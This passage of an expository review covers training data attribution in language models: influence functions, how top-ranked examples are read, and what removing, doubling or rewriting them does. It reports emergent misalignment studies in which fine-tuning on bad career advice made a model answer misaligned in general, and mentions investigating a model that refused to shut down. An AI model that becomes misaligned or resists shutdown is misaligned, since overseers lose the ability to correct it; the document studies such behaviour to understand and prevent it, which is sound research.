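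Each model had 500 documents for each of 40 questions, or 20,000 counting repeats. Answers appeared in 30 of these for the smaller model and 15 for the larger one. Someone who read only the first ten documents for a question would usually have found no answer, unless the answers were clustered at the top.

For reasoning questions, the full answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 7.4% of queries in the smaller model and for none in the larger one. Missing data doesn't fully explain this, because Ruis and colleagues found documents outside the top 500 that contained steps of the calculation for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

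Chang and colleagues compared finding text that supports a fact with finding text that changes the model. They used 5,415 facts and two collections of text, one containing 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and the other containing the 365 million passages on which they had trained their 8-billion-parameter model. They measured a retrieved text's influence by training the finished model on it for one more step and recording how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

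| Collection and method | Facts with supporting text in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences, BM25 | 77% | 0.41% |
| Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar | 50% | 0.90% |
| Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact | 100% | 0.52% |
| Training passages, BM25 | 85% | 0.83% |
| Training passages, TrackStar | 52% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding supporting text, but the texts TrackStar retrieved had more than twice the effect on the model. They even had more effect than sentences known to state the fact. The test favours TrackStar, because one training step moves the model along the text's gradient, and TrackStar selects texts whose gradients point towards the answer. The test also measures what the finished model would gain from seeing a text now, which can differ from what it gained during training.

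A passage can state a fact without having taught it to the model. If a thousand passages state that Munich is in Germany, the model may learn this from the early ones and change very little on the rest, because it already predicts their content. Keyword search can't identify which passages mattered, since all thousand support the fact equally well. Gradients taken at the end of training can also miss the early passages, just as they can underrate memorised examples. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason why supporting passages were less common at the top for the most frequent facts.

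A text can also help with a fact without stating it. The model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the man's first name. For a query about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that the writer was born in Amsterdam. Other top passages were noise. For the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics.

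Sindlinger and colleagues' results also suggest that models can often get a fact right without training on a direct statement of it. Their Wikipedia model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the corpus supported right. They then removed the sentences naming both entities in a fact, along with many that named only one, and retrained the model. It failed on 261 of the 660 facts but still got the other 400 or so right. The filter may have missed some mentions, but the model could also have inferred many of the answers from related text.

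When a model gets a fact wrong, the highest-ranked training examples rarely contain a false statement that would explain the error. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 wrong answers and found that only 7.1% of the top ten passages supported the answer the model gave. Many of these answers were wrong only according to the answer key. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the key listed him as a comedian. Far more of the passages only partially matched the query, which suggests that the model was guessing.

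Supporting passages ranked higher in larger models and later in training, so influence and support may align more closely as models improve. However, in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, precision for reflexives was higher in the models trained on less text.

### Wrong labels and look-alikes at the harmful end

In image classifiers, the most harmful examples are often images with the wrong label. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a small network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s after relabelling 20% of the 9s as 4s. They averaged each training image's score over all misread test images. A single cut-off on that average caught almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the other images. There were about 1,190 wrong labels and 10,600 other images, so roughly 96% of the images beyond the cut-off had wrong labels. For one misread 9, the ten most harmful images were all 9s labelled as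 4s, and the ten most helpful were all correctly labelled 9s.

The result was much weaker for chest X-rays, where Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive diagnoses for one disease to negative. Three of the ten most harmful scans for one misclassified patient had a changed label. This is weak evidence, although they consider it significant on the grounds that only 20% of the scans had changed labels. If that rate were right, ten random scans would include three or more changed labels about a third of the time. Because they changed only positive diagnoses, the overall rate was probably closer to 10%, which would lower that chance to about 7%. Some of the other harmful scans had odd patterns or artefacts.

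Correctly labelled images can also be harmful if they look like the query but belong to another class. When a network trained on the original digits misread a 4 as a 2, six of the ten most influential images were 2s that looked like the misread 4, and all six were harmful. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes a sheep that a network mistook for a dog. The most harmful training images were a dalmatian that resembled the sheep and a photograph of a dog and a sheep together. The paper's method marks the part of each training image that matters most, and in the second photograph it marked the dog, which helps explain why an image containing a sheep was harmful.

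Influence scores also tend to find a particular kind of wrong label. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) compared four ways of summarising an example's influence, on image and tabular data. Self-influence worked well for random wrong labels when more than 10% of the labels were wrong. None of the four could find anomalies such as pictures of clothing mixed in with handwritten digits, possibly in part because influence was calculated from the last layer only. Searches for wrong labels also usually involve inspecting many more than the top ten examples. The review *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) measures how many wrong labels turn up when someone inspects between 10% and 50% of the training set.

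There is less evidence about harmful examples in language models, but it similarly suggests that a harmful text often deals with the same kind of question as the query and answers it differently. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the query is a refusal to predict when AI will take over the world. A helpful training example declines to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland, while a harmful one confidently answers a doubtful question about music. This is a single example, chosen for illustration.

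Ruis and colleagues found that, for reasoning questions, text from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, was about ten times as common at the top of the ranking as in the training data. The pattern at the bottom was similar, so you can't tell from a document's source which end of the ranking it belongs to.

### Why both ends resemble the query

The last layer of a classifier shows why this happens. Write $h$ for the features that the layer receives for an image, and $e$ for its errors, which are the predicted probability of each class minus 1 for the labelled class and minus 0 for the others. The gradient for the layer's weights is made up of the products of these errors and features. If the query $q$ is the correct label of a test image, and the curvature matrix is left out, the score of training image $z$ is

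$$s(z) = (e_q \cdot e_z)\,(h_q \cdot h_z).$$

The left bracket compares the errors and the right bracket compares the features. Suppose a network gives the correct label, "sheep", a probability of only 0.2 for a test image, and gives each of four training images' own labels a probability of 0.7:

| Training image | Error product | Feature similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep that looks like the query | +0.48 | 0.90 | +0.43 |
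| Sheep that looks very different | +0.48 | 0.05 | +0.02 |
| Dog that looks very different | −0.48 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Dog that looks like the query | −0.48 | 0.90 | −0.43 |

The two images that look like the query rank at opposite ends, and the other two rank in the middle. In this example, the label determines the sign of the score and the resemblance determines most of its size. A large error can partly offset a weaker resemblance. An image with the wrong label often has both a large error and a strong resemblance to correctly labelled images, so it tends to rank near an end.

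The curvature matrix changes which features count as similar and can make the similarity negative, so an image with the same label can be harmful, as happened with the harmful 7s in Koh and Liang's experiment. In a language model, each next token acts as a label. A passage on the same subject that continues differently from the query has similar features but opposing errors, so it should be harmful.

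Any method that compares gradients will therefore tend to put related examples at both ends, even if it misjudges which of them mattered most.

### What readers make of ten examples

A few related examples can easily suggest a convincing explanation. Suppose that any text on the query's subject has a one-in-five chance of fitting a reader's theory about the model by coincidence. The chance that at least one of ten such texts fits is then 89%. A reader who considers several theories will almost certainly find support for one of them.

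The slope questions studied by Ruis and colleagues show that a memorable finding may rest on only a few documents. Documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics, appeared in the larger model's top 100 for all 20 questions, but there were only eight of them, filling 51 of the 2,000 places. They may well have mattered, since eight documents out of 5 million would almost never appear this often by chance. Another result from the study better supports the wider claim that the model learns procedures from its data. Documents tended to have similar scores across questions that need the same calculation, but mostly not across control questions that only looked similar.

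A short list is more convincing when the researcher knows how common each kind of text is. *Small edits, large models* (2026) measured the influence of 236 training documents, half of which contained edits by animal-welfare advocates. For questions about animal welfare, all ten of the most helpful documents contained these edits, in each of five training runs. By chance, all ten would contain them in fewer than one in a thousand rankings. For general questions about the same subjects, half of the top ten contained them, as expected by chance.

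Researchers know little about how people use such lists. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, interviewed ten people who work with machine learning, none of whom had heard of training data attribution. They then asked 31 model developers to set up a tool for investigating a misidentified bird and a wrong credit score. The developers could choose to see between one and ten training examples, and they chose ten 64% of the time and never fewer than three. Some may have wanted more than ten, although some said that the group of examples should stay small enough to manage.

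The developers wanted a group of examples partly to check their own theories of the error, which varied with their experience. Some suspected that the training images weren't diverse enough and wanted to add more. This is a reasonable way to debug a model, but it can lead people to notice only the examples that fit their theory. Nguyen and colleagues asked what developers wanted to see, but not whether seeing it helped them find the real cause.

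It is also unclear what an influential example explains. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) points out that such examples come without a contrast case, the alternative outcome the explanation is meant to rule out, so two people can understand the same example differently. A photograph of a tiger could explain why a model answered "tiger" and not "lion", or why it detected an animal at all. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, considers influential examples harder to interpret than examples that are merely similar to the query, and calls for more user studies.

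One safeguard is to hide the scores. A researcher could mix the top ten examples with ten keyword matches and ten random texts of similar length, then ask someone who hasn't seen the ranking which ones explain the behaviour. If that person picks the keyword matches as often as the top ten, the top ten offer no more visible support for the explanation than a keyword search would.

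## What happens when top-ranked examples are removed, repeated or rewritten

Reading a list of top-ranked examples shows only whether they look relevant. To find out whether they affected the model, a researcher has to change them and retrain it. In the malware detector, removing high-scoring examples had a far larger effect than removing random ones. In CIFAR-100, removing them mostly hurt the test images it was expected to hurt. Experiments on language models have given less consistent results.

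### Removing each end of a ranking

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, then asked it 44 questions, many unrelated to careers. A second model graded ten answers to each question from 0 to 9. About 45% of the answers scored below 3, which counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of answers were acceptable.

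The query came from the model's own graded answers. For each question, it contrasted the worse answers with the better ones to cancel out what they shared. Here, a "helpful" example makes misaligned answers more likely.

Paulo and colleagues ranked the training examples with EK-FAC influence functions, removed a fifth of them, and retrained. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. They trained 12 models for each condition, one for each combination of four random starting points and three data orders.

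| Examples removed | Ranked by influence | Ranked by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 45% misaligned | about 45% misaligned |
| Top 20% | about 40% | little change |
| Bottom 20% | almost 55% | about 47% |
| Random 20% | little change | little change |

Each average covers 5,280 answers, 440 from each of twelve models, so chance variation in the answers alone would move it by only about 0.7 percentage points. Differences between training runs add to this, but the gap of almost 15 points between the two ends is large. Fewer training steps don't explain the gap either, because the results hardly changed when Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to make up for the removed ones. An example's length and the model's loss on it were poor predictors of the effect of removing it.

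Examples at the top and bottom of the ranking look different. One of the most influential answers advises someone returning to work to claim they were undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a free beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience. High-scoring answers were more often plainly wrong and overconfident, but these traits explained only part of the ranking. Choosing training data by another language model's grades for such traits changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence.

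### Weak examples and the middle of the ranking

A model trained only on low-scoring advice still became misaligned, even though removing that advice from the full set made misalignment worse. These results can both be true because a negative score means that an example pulls the behaviour below the level the other examples would produce, and such an example can still be harmful on its own. Suppose a model starts at 0 and training moves it to the average of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which is 6. Removing the 2 raises the average to 7, but training on the 2 alone would still move the model up from 0.

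To test the middle of the ranking, Paulo and colleagues split the full ranking into tenths and trained separate models on each. The top tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the bottom tenth about 20 points below. The tenths in between mostly followed the predicted order, with some exceptions. A few extreme examples couldn't produce that order, because they would all be in the top or bottom tenth.

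The removal results roughly fit this gradual decline. If the rate falls evenly from one tenth to the next, and a mixture's rate is the average of its parts, removing the top fifth should lower misalignment by about 4.4 points and removing the bottom fifth should raise it equally. Misalignment actually fell by about 5 points in the first case and rose by nearly 10 in the second, so the bottom fifth reduced misalignment more than simple averaging predicts.

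Each tenth contains 590 examples, so this experiment can't show whether the first ten examples matter more than the next ten. In another experiment, Paulo and colleagues trained models on only 1% of the data, or 59 examples, repeated until the number of training steps matched the full run. The top 1% produced most of the usual misalignment, while the bottom 1% barely raised it. The top 1% can therefore be enough to produce the behaviour, but it isn't necessary, since removing the whole top fifth didn't eliminate the behaviour.

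The ranking depends partly on the model. Influence scores from different training runs of the same model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for a similar set of bad advice about cars, and some were negative for career and educational advice. In every other model tested, from the Qwen and Llama families, removing the most influential fifth left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. But filtering OLMo's training data with another model's scores usually produced a smaller difference between these two removals than using OLMo's own scores.

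### Deleting, doubling and rewriting the same examples

A second study from September 2026 found much weaker effects from removal. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 general examples, and measured how often the models declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. For each model, they took the 1,600 most helpful and the 1,600 most harmful examples (2.5% of the data each). They retrained the model without each group, then with each group counted twice, and compared the results with the same changes to random examples.

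Neither change reliably did better than the same change to randomly chosen examples, and some effects were the opposite of what was expected. For instance, deleting helpful examples should make a model decline less often, but sometimes it declined more often. Using different weights instead of doubling them, or changing the number of examples to 800 or 3,200, didn't reveal a consistent pattern either.

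They then kept the questions in the selected examples but replaced the responses. The table shows how often each model declined to answer unanswerable questions after the new responses did so too:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Most helpful rewritten | Most harmful rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
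| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting examples from either end of the ranking had a larger effect than rewriting random examples in all four models, although the difference was small for the harmful examples in Gemma. Responses that encouraged answering had the opposite effect. Rewriting more examples generally strengthened the change, which lasted through training better than the effects of deleting or doubling examples. The models also declined answerable questions somewhat more often, but their scores on general mathematics and reasoning tests changed little.

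Luo and colleagues found the same contrast in refusals of unsafe requests. Rewriting the top-ranked examples changed the model's behaviour considerably in either direction, while deleting or doubling them had small and inconsistent effects. Strengthening refusals also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Replacing an example's response can affect a model much more than deleting the example, as a two-class classifier illustrates. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, its error is 0.1, and the gradient is proportional to that error. Deleting the example removes a push of size 0.1, while switching its label replaces that push with one of size 0.9 in the opposite direction, a total change of 1.0. To a first approximation, the switch therefore has ten times the effect. A language model's response consists of many tokens, but the same reasoning applies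 when the model already fits the original response well.

This explains why rewriting is effective, but not why it works better on top-ranked examples than on random ones. That is probably because both ends of an influence ranking contain text that resembles the query. Many of the selected examples involved questions with no reliable answer, including some that the original response answered anyway. In the 1-billion-parameter model, choosing examples by the absolute value of their scores also worked well and beat most other selection methods.

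The rewriting experiment therefore shows that influence scores can find questions for which a different answer would change the models' behaviour, not that the original examples taught the models when to decline. This is useful for changing a model, but it is weaker evidence of where a behaviour came from.

Rankings transferred partly between models in this study. The two OLMo2 models shared 41.5% of their 1,600 most helpful examples and 49.5% of their most harmful ones, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. But 12–15% of Gemma's most harmful examples were among the most helpful for the other three models. For the larger models, rewriting questions chosen with the smallest model's ranking still generally worked better than rewriting random ones.

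### When filtering does no better than chance

The two studies from September chose behaviours that were clearly present in the training data. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove a wider range of habits from a chat model, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument or telling upset users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned an earlier version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 documents, removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% of documents for each habit, and retrained.

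They ranked the documents in several ways, using EK-FAC, the model's internal activations and a second language model as a judge. For most habits, none of these did clearly better than removing random documents. For example, only about 0.2% of documents, or roughly 50, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings", yet removing 2,500 top-ranked documents didn't make the model use the phrase about valid feelings less. Removing the bold markers from the training text didn't reduce the model's use of bold either.

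Unlike the other habits, refusal decreased when the top-ranked documents were removed. Adding the top 25% to a model trained only on programming problems brought it back. Most of the other habits appeared even in the model trained only on programming.

Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that this fine-tuning didn't teach most of the habits. The model had already seen conversations and worked reasoning in an earlier stage of training, so almost any chat-like data may have been enough to make it act like an assistant and show those habits. When they started from a version without that earlier stage, filtering worked somewhat better. Just starting the model's reasoning with "Okay" also moved its behaviour towards that of the fine-tuned model.

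This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Further tests suggested that fine-tuning did teach the model to validate feelings, yet filtering mostly failed for that habit too. The measurements also mixed each habit with the general ability to hold a conversation. The fine-tuned model gave a usable answer only 49% of the time, and retrained models that showed less of a habit were often worse assistants overall.

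They checked their methods on an easier problem, mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method removed 6,000 of the 12,000 documents:

| How they chose the documents | Risky documents removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Model activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
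| Classifier on model activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| True source labels | 6,000 | 0.0% |

With 800 answers per condition, the difference between EK-FAC and random removal is only about one standard error. EK-FAC barely worked even where the responsible data were known, so its failure on the chat habits is weak evidence about those habits. The judge's failure is more informative because the judge could identify nearly all the risky documents. Its poor results on the other habits suggest that no small, recognisable group of documents was responsible.

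Influence functions also did badly in an earlier test. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20 harmful examples mixed with different numbers of harmless ones. They then traced harmful answers to the training data with three gradient-based methods and checked how often the top-ranked example was harmful. For Llama 2, the results were:

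| Harmful share of the data (also the chance rate) | Gradient-based methods | Similarity of internal representations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5–95% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29–53% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |

A success rate of 0.1% is far below the 8% that random choice would give. The same few harmless examples probably ranked first for almost every query, which can happen when examples have large gradients. The methods did somewhat better than chance across the top 20 examples, of which 13–14% were harmful.

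This test assumes that the harmful examples were the influential ones. That is reasonable for the harmful examples as a group, since models fine-tuned only on harmless examples stayed safe, but that result doesn't show which harmful example mattered for a particular answer. So Li and colleagues also trained new models on smaller sets made up of the examples each method ranked highest. For recognising emotions and transforming sentences, sets chosen by influence produced worse models than sets chosen by similarity. For simple arithmetic, models trained on any method's set did about as well as models trained on the full data.

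They suggest three reasons for the failures. One is that damping can outweigh the curvature matrix, so that the influence function does little more than compare gradients. This fits the similar results from methods with and without curvature. Another is that the gradients may be unreliable because it is unclear when fine-tuning has converged.

Their other argument is less convincing. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the parameters as far as fine-tuning on harmless ones, but only the harmful examples made the model unsafe, so they conclude that parameter changes are a poor guide to behaviour. The result shows only that the distance the parameters move is a poor guide, and an influence score also depends on the direction.

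### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the researchers changed different shares of their data. Paulo and colleagues removed 1,180 examples, which were 20% of their dataset, while Luo and colleagues removed 1,600, which were 2.5% of theirs. The first dataset also contained only bad advice, while the second was mostly ordinary instructions. The effect of deleting 2.5% could easily be too small to distinguish from differences between training runs. The share removed can't be the whole explanation, though, because raising it to 5% didn't help, and Rosser and Lee removed up to 25%.

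Very small removals sometimes have measurable effects. In *LoRIF* (2026), removing the 128 top-ranked examples, about 0.06% of the training data, raised a small GPT-2 model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by about 0.9. Two attribution methods gave almost the same result, within the margin of error. Removing so few examples shortens training only slightly, which can't account for much of the rise. Shorter training could account for much of the rise at the larger removal sizes, which went up to 25%.

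Redundancy probably matters more than size. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, a random 5% of the bad advice caused slightly more misalignment than the full set. Removing the top 20% leaves sixteen times that amount, so it would be surprising if misalignment disappeared. The training data behind the chat habits Rosser and Lee studied may be even more redundant, since programming problems alone could bring out most of those habits. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* finds that redundant and distracting documents make attribution methods perform worse. If ten thousand documents each support a habit a little, removing the top 10% may have little effect even if the scores are accurate.

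There is also a gap between the tiny changes in weight that influence functions describe and the full-sized changes in these experiments. In linear regression, giving a point extra weight $\epsilon$ changes the coefficients by exactly

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,r_i}{1+\epsilon h_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the residual and $h_i$ the leverage, as before. Deletion means $\epsilon=-1$ and doubling means $\epsilon=1$. The influence function leaves out the denominator, so it predicts equal and opposite effects. For the far point in the earlier five-point example, with a leverage of 0.783, it predicts a change of 0.085 in the slope either way. Deleting the point actually raises the slope by 0.391, while doubling it lowers the slope by only 0.048.

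Some of Li's team measured this gap in a later paper, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They trained a logistic regression on pictures of clothing, where they could calculate the effects accurately. Rankings based on deleting an example differed from rankings based on giving it more weight, even though neither involved an approximation. When they compared an influence function with the effect it was supposed to estimate, the two rankings agreed less as the change in weight grew. Rankings can therefore disagree either because a method is inaccurate or because the methods estimate different effects.

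The choice of query had a similar effect. In the clothing experiment, ranking examples by their effect on the query's loss gave a very different order from ranking them by their effect on the raw output for the correct class. Paulo and colleagues built their query from graded answers, which are close to the behaviour they later measured. They also got similar results with a query based on only half the questions, so the ranking wasn't just fitted to the test. Luo and colleagues' query was the average log-probability of 300 prepared responses, whereas their test measured whether the model declined in its own words. An example could make those responses more likely without making the model decline more often.

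The query may also help explain why EK-FAC worked for Paulo and colleagues but hardly at all in Rosser and Lee's financial test. In Paulo and colleagues' similar mixture of half good and half bad advice, a randomly chosen bad example scored above a randomly chosen good one 91.7% of the time. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, removing the top half would catch about 84% of the bad examples, compared with the 71% EK-FAC caught in the financial test. But the projects also differed in data and other details, so the query is only one possible cause.

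How well a method appears to work also depends on the baseline. In the financial test, removal with EK-FAC lowered misalignment by 6.6 points compared with no removal, but random removal lowered it by 4.8. A harmfulness classifier is a much stronger baseline when the data contain both good and bad examples. In Paulo and colleagues' mixture, WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly, and filtering with it changed misalignment about as much as filtering with EK-FAC. When every example was bad, WildGuard's scores were less useful and influence scores did better. Influence scores seem most useful for ranking examples that all look relevant, since a classifier or a judge can often find the relevant ones with less compute.

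### Is retraining the right test?

Researchers often judge attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score. They train many models on random subsets of the data, add up the influence scores of the examples in each subset, and check how well the totals predict the models' behaviour. This assumes that the effect of removing a group of examples roughly equals the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for data attribution, states this assumption explicitly.

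These subsets often contain half the data, so the test averages over the whole ranking. A method could do well on it but still put the wrong ten examples at the top. Some papers therefore test the ends of the ranking separately. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) scores GPT-2 on 100 random halves of the data. It also removes the 50 to 300 top-ranked passages and compares the result with random removal. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) comes closer to how people use a short list. It retrains from scratch without the top examples for one generated sentence and measures how much the loss on that sentence changes.

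K and Søgaard rejected retraining as the standard for single examples because it is a noisy test. The noise is easier to manage for groups of examples. Paulo and colleagues' 12 runs per condition were enough to distinguish the top of their ranking from the bottom.

A behaviour can also survive the removal of the top-ranked examples even when the influence method is accurate. Suppose a thousand documents support a behaviour and any hundred of them would be enough to produce it. An accurate method would predict almost no change from removing the top hundred, and retraining would confirm the prediction. A researcher who checks only whether the behaviour went away might conclude that the method failed. Comparing the predicted and actual sizes of the change avoids this mistake, but filtering experiments usually use only the ranking.

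In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge attribution by whether it leads to better decisions about what to train on next. A ranking of documents applies mainly to the training run that produced it, but if researchers can work out what the top documents have in common, they can use that property to select new data without calculating influence again. They propose testing rules based on such properties against less resource-intensive selection methods on a new collection of text, counting the resources used to find the rules. They say that their position fails if the rules don't do better with the same total resources.

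Work by Coalson and colleagues shows why a failed removal can still be informative. The researchers traced toxic output in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33%, but made the model's perplexity 21% worse. Whole documents were too coarse a unit, because their scores reflected common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text as well as toxic passages. The researchers then subtracted the influence on non-toxic queries and penalised only dense clusters of high-scoring tokens, about 2% of the total. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level, with little loss of fluency.

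Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments, so whether attribution can meet their standard is still unknown. The standard also suits some purposes better than others. As they acknowledge, data that helped to form an ability may be useless once the model has it, so a correct account of what a model learned from can be a poor guide to what to train it on next. A developer choosing data needs that guide, but someone investigating why a model refused to shut down needs the correct account, and a better training mix wouldn't show that the account was right.

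## Why the highest individual scores can miss the group that matters

Documents that support the same behaviour can each score close to zero, even though removing them all would eliminate the behaviour. To learn what the behaviour depends on, a researcher has to find the group, and inspecting the documents with the highest individual scores may not reveal it.

The most influential set of size $k$ is the $k$ examples that, when removed together, change the query's measurement most in a chosen direction. If individual effects simply added up, this set would consist of the $k$ highest-ranked examples.

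### A regression with a duplicated point

In the earlier five-point regression, removing the point (6, 3.0) raised the slope by 0.391. Suppose the data contain that point twice.

| Points removed | Slope | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.561 | |
| One copy of (6, 3.0) | 0.609 | +0.048 |
| Both copies | 1.000 | +0.439 |

Removing one copy has about an eighth of the effect that removing the single point had, because the other copy still pulls the line down. Removing both has 9.2 times the effect of removing one. First-order scores miss this because they predict a change of 0.027 for each copy and only twice that, 0.054, for the pair, which is an eighth of the real change from removing both.

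*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) calls influence joint when points that matter little alone matter a lot together, and masked when a point looks unimportant until others are removed. The two copies have joint influence, and each masks the other.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give an exact formula for copies in linear regression. If a point appears $c$ times and each copy has leverage $h$, then

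$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

Here $h$ is 0.439, which gives the factor of 9.2. The ratio is always greater than $c$ and grows without bound as $ch$ approaches 1, where the copies alone determine some direction of the fit.

The two copies still rank highest in this example, with nearly twice the effect of any other point. Adding the point (3, 0.8) changes that and makes the slope 0.532.

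| Points removed | Change in slope |
|---|---|
| (3, 0.8) | +0.029 |
| One copy of (6, 3.0) | +0.021 |
| (3, 0.8) and one copy | +0.077 |
| Both copies | +0.121 |
| All three | +0.468 |

The new point has the highest individual score, followed by one of the copies. But the most influential pair is the two copies, which together change the slope over 50% more than the two top-scoring points do. A ranked list can't show that the most influential pair excludes the most influential point, because its top two always include its top one.

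### Near-duplicates in trained models

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, found masking in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They used 1,500 question-and-answer records, of which 1,000 were unique. The other 500 were 100 original records and four near-duplicates of each, made by replacing one token of the answer at random. They fine-tuned the model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of the records. For each record, they then compared the models trained with it to the models trained without it by their average loss on every record in the set.

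| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the record on itself | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Overlap between the model's answer and the true one (0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |

When a record with four near-duplicates was missing from the training set, at least one of the duplicates was still there 15 times out of 16. The record's self-influence therefore mostly measured what it added beyond its duplicates. The model reproduced the answers in these duplicated records far more closely than those in unique records, so using self-influence to look for memorised text would have ranked the most exposed records lowest.

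Meeus and colleagues suggest looking at how much each training example influences a record, and in particular at the gap between the two largest values. They tried this on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, without planting any duplicates. Among images with above-median self-influence, the six with the smallest gaps each had a near-duplicate in the data. One image's influence on itself was 0.6680, and its near-duplicate's influence on it was 0.6681.

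Different wordings of a fact can cause similar problems. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, from October 2026, tests this with invented facts, so the model can only have learned them from the fine-tuning documents. Each of 50 facts appears in between 1 and 50 differently worded documents. If a fact has 20 documents, the test counts how many of them are in the method's top 20. A random ranking would find about 2% of them, however many documents there are.

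One task teaches the model functions that always return the same value. On this task, the share for TRAK fell from about 90% with one document per fact to below 10% with 50. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%, and the other gradient methods never exceeded 35%. Adding distractors, which copy the wording of the query but concern an irrelevant function, reduced TRAK's share to almost zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. Keyword search did well throughout, partly because the functions had distinctive names.

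A low score for one of 50 equivalent documents isn't necessarily a mistake, since the test measures how much of the whole group a method finds, not the effect of removing one document. But the methods missed some of the documents because of how they calculate scores. The words that state a well-learned fact have tiny gradients, as well-fitted examples generally do, and averaging over the document dilutes them further. Using a loss function that doesn't shrink these gradients, and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens, raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

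Changing the loss also helped in a retraining test on real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy by 8% with the old loss and by 40% with the new one. Keeping only ten tokens made little difference in this test.

### What duplication does to a top-ten list

Meeus and colleagues describe near-duplicates as widespread in the training data of language models. Exact copies of a passage have identical gradients, so a method that works from one finished model gives them identical scores. If a passage with twelve copies scores highest, the copies fill a top-ten list and the reader sees only one text. If instead the copies have lowered one another's scores enough, none of them appears, even though as a group they may matter more than anything on the list.

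Searching only part of the data makes duplication harder to notice. In a random scan of 1% of a corpus, a passage with 100 copies turns up about once and looks unique, so there is no sign that its score is low because of the 99 other copies.

Merging copies before ranking deals with exact duplicates and light edits, but it won't catch fifty articles that state the same fact in different words. To handle such cases, a researcher can group related documents and rank the groups, usually by the sum of their members' scores.

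### Adding up individual scores

Koh, Ang and colleagues tested summed influence scores in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), using logistic regressions on five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. Some groups contained examples that shared feature values or clustered together, and others contained the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring examples for a query. They compared the summed scores with the results of retraining.

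The sums were usually too small, often by a wide margin, but they put the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. So summed scores can work well for comparing groups chosen in advance, such as different data sources. The agreement was better when training penalised large weights more strongly, but Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which it breaks down.

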